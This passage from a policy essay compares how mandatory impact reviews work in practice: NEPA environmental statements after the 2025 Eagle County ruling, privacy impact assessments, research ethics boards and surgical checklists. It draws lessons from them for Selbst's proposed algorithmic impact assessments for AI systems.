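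Federal agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA lawsuits and 32 court orders halting work each year between 2001 and 2013. Reviews are slow even without a lawsuit. The Energy Department's impact statements took 33 months and cost $5.8 million on average between 2003 and 2012.

The threat of a lawsuit also affects which projects get a full review. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson describe, Forest Service officials deciding whether to write a full statement often ranked how likely a lawsuit was above the likely environmental effects. Some of the most careful reviews may therefore go to the projects with the best-organized opponents, which may not be the most harmful projects.

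### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge an environmental impact statement. The case was about a new 88-mile crude oil railroad in Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had ruled that the federal rail regulator should have considered the extra drilling and refining the line would lead to. The Supreme Court reversed this decision 8–0, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

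Since the Supreme Court's *Eagle County* decision, agencies reviewing a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) no longer have to analyze the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that they don't control. Courts must also give agencies "substantial" deference (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). The justices called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*).

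Two lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which often sues the government over regulation, welcomed the ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). They argue that lower courts had enforced the procedure so strictly that it was "oftentimes fatal to federal projects". The White House council also withdrew its binding NEPA rules in 2025. If agencies took the statements seriously because of those rules and the courts, the statements will probably become less thorough and have less effect. It is too early to tell, because most statements take years to write.

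### Two departments under the same privacy law

In 2002 Congress created a privacy review loosely modeled on NEPA. A federal agency must complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys a system that holds information about identifiable people. White House guidance directs the agency to describe the risks and alternatives, and to list the choices it made "as a result of performing the PIA", which is a more direct question about the review's effect than most other forms include.

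In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how two departments carried out this duty for the same technology, chips that a device can read from a distance. The State Department's assessment of its plan to put the chips in passports was a page and a half long and did not discuss risks or alternatives. The Department of Homeland Security planned to put them in the forms that foreign visitors carry, and its assessments ran to 48 single-spaced pages on the system's design, privacy threats and safeguards.

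The outcomes don't show that the longer document changed more. The State Department's assessment was poor, but the department still modified its passport significantly after outsiders criticized the passport's security. Homeland Security's system followed its assessments, but the department dropped it in 2007 because the chips could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments contributed greatly to the scrutiny that led to this decision. That is plausible, but tests at the border had also exposed the problem.

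They attribute the difference between the documents to the departments' staff, culture and expertise. Even so, Homeland Security reported no complete, current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 16% across the government. A department can therefore do one careful assessment and skip most of the others. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its systems, so these figures are not very reliable.

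Later reviews found similar problems. GAO reported that agencies did not always start assessments early enough to affect decisions, and that privacy staff could not always hold their colleagues accountable. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that has sued for these documents, listed the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Postal Service among the agencies that had failed to complete required assessments. The law has no public comment stage, and in 2006 a court refused to order the release of drafts. Outsiders usually see an assessment too late to change more than details.

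### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards have more power than any of the city advisory boards, which city councils can ignore. Congress required ethics boards in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. A US board has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone who is not a scientist. It reads the research plan and the consent form, and then approves the study, requires changes or rejects it. If it rejects a study, the university's leaders can't overrule the decision.

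Ethics boards rarely reject a study. In a national survey from the mid-1970s, which Bradford Gray and colleagues published in *Science* in 1978, boards asked for changes or more information in more than half of proposals and rejected fewer than 1%. As with the cities' refusal rates, counting only rejections would make the reviews look like a formality.

It is much less clear that the changes protect anyone. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of US ethics boards and found none that measured how well boards protect participants. Many of the changes are to consent forms. In a 2003 study, Michael Paasche-Orlow and colleagues checked the reading level of the sample consent text that medical schools' boards gave to researchers. Of the 61 schools that had set a reading-level standard for consent forms, only 8% met it in their own text.

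Boards also disagree with each other. When Lee Green and colleagues submitted one low-risk study of clinics to 43 sites, one site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. So some of the changes boards require probably reflect the reviewers' habits more than the risks.

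The boards could still be preventing a lot of harm. That would be hard to detect, because serious injuries in research are rare and nearly every US institution that does medical research has a board, which leaves no good comparison group. Institutions can also be penalized when a board fails. In 2001, a healthy volunteer died in a Johns Hopkins asthma study after the board had missed published evidence that the inhaled chemical could damage the lungs. Federal regulators then suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. Surveillance ordinances don't expose police departments to any comparable penalty.

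### Surgical checklists

Surgery has the best data on whether mandatory questions improve results. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks whether the patient has had antibiotics.

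Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario's government then made hospitals report publicly on whether they used a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 Ontario hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations, and found no significant improvement.

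| Study | Design | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Two Norwegian hospitals, 2015 | Random order of adoption | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| South Carolina, 2017 | 14 hospitals that completed a program, compared with 44 others | 3.38% to 2.84%, no significant change elsewhere | Not the main measure |

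The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range includes a small benefit but excludes the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

The 2009 study's design may explain part of the difference. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements could have contributed to its results, and teams may have been more careful because researchers were watching them. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of dying to begin with.

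How the hospitals adopted the checklist probably matters too. In the 2009 study, local leaders trained the surgical teams and worked with the researchers. Ontario's hospitals had to report that they used the checklist, and nearly all of them did, but the researchers studying them could not see what happened in the operating rooms. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed because teams weren't really using it.

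The later studies mostly support this explanation. The Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues is stronger evidence than the 2009 study because it introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in a random order. The South Carolina hospitals volunteered for a long program of training and coaching, and the ones that finished may have been better run. Training did not always help, since a Michigan program built around a checklist produced no improvement over hospitals that hadn't joined.

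### What Selbst takes from environmental law

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst considers a similar duty for companies that build AI. He thinks an assessment is meant to make developers think about harm early, while a system is still easy to change, and to produce a record that lawmakers and the public can learn from.

He expects the early thinking to work only in companies "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". Only the company knows enough to do the assessment, so it can always do the work badly, and it has reason to because it wants to make money and avoid lawsuits. The record can be useful even if many companies cooperate only partly, because regulators can learn from it which design choices lead to which harms and then write specific rules.

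Selbst prefers NEPA's open-ended questions to Canada's questionnaire, which consists mostly of fixed choices. If a company building a hiring tool answered that it uses personal data from a single source, a regulator would learn very little about why the tool turned out to be biased. If the company had to explain which data it chose, why, and what effects it expected, someone could trace the problem later. Fixed questions also cover only the harms that the people who wrote them already know about.

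His argument for open questions is convincing when the aim is to learn. But long answers take time to read, as Seattle's volunteers found, and language models have made them easy to produce without thought. Open answers also can't trigger stricter rules automatically, as Canada's scores do. A form could use fixed questions to decide how much review a system needs, and open ones for the systems that need the most.

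Selbst concedes that assessments may be the wrong tool in some cases. Face recognition, for example, may be dangerous enough to regulate directly. Legislators may also get only one chance to pass a law, and could use it on a weak assessment requirement.

### What the more effective reviews have in common

The clearest effects come from reviews in which people can act on an answer before the work starts. If a surgical team finds that nobody has given the antibiotics, someone can give them. An ethics board can withhold approval until a researcher changes the plan. A federal agency that ignores an alternative risks a court order. Privacy assessments lacked equally strong enforcement, and agencies often finished them late or not at all.

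A review does not always need the power to stop the work. Surgical checklists improved care in some hospitals without outside enforcement, but those hospitals already wanted fewer deaths, and the checklist helped staff do something they agreed with. A police department that wants plate readers has less reason to welcome a question about civil liberties. The more a review's questions conflict with what the organization wants, the more the review depends on outside enforcement.

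Considering real alternatives also seems to help, as it did with the drilling projects. Few AI forms require this, and the Canadian form is worded in favor of deployment.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An effect is much easier to measure in surgery. Reliably detecting a fall in the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8% takes about 3,600 operations before the change and as many after it, roughly the number in the 2009 study. Seattle made 31 known decisions under its ordinance in about eight years. Most checklist items also have a known right answer, while people disagree about how long police should keep a record of where someone drove.

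NEPA can apply to private projects such as pipelines because they usually need a federal permit. AI releases do not need one, so a court would have nothing to suspend unless Congress created a permit requirement.

A railroad also stays on the route assessed in its environmental statement, but a company can update an AI model every few months, and customers can use it in ways the assessment didn't cover. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses environmental statements as a guide but argues that the documents for AI must change along with the system. A 33-month review would often end after the model it covered had been replaced.

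Environmental law also lets an agency write a broad review of a whole program and then shorter ones for each site, an approach that might carry over better to AI. Zapatka and Landau found that these site reviews were faster than full statements, although they did not count the time spent on the broad review. An AI developer could assess the model once, and each hospital or police department could then assess only its own use. That would work only if the developer's assessment were accurate and open to the customers who relied on it, and the privacy professionals' complaints about vague vendor assessments suggest that it often wouldn't be.

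Ethics boards protect people who know they are in a study and can usually leave it. Drivers can't opt out of license plate readers, and job applicants rarely know that software screened them, so reviewers of AI have to look for harm that nobody has reported.
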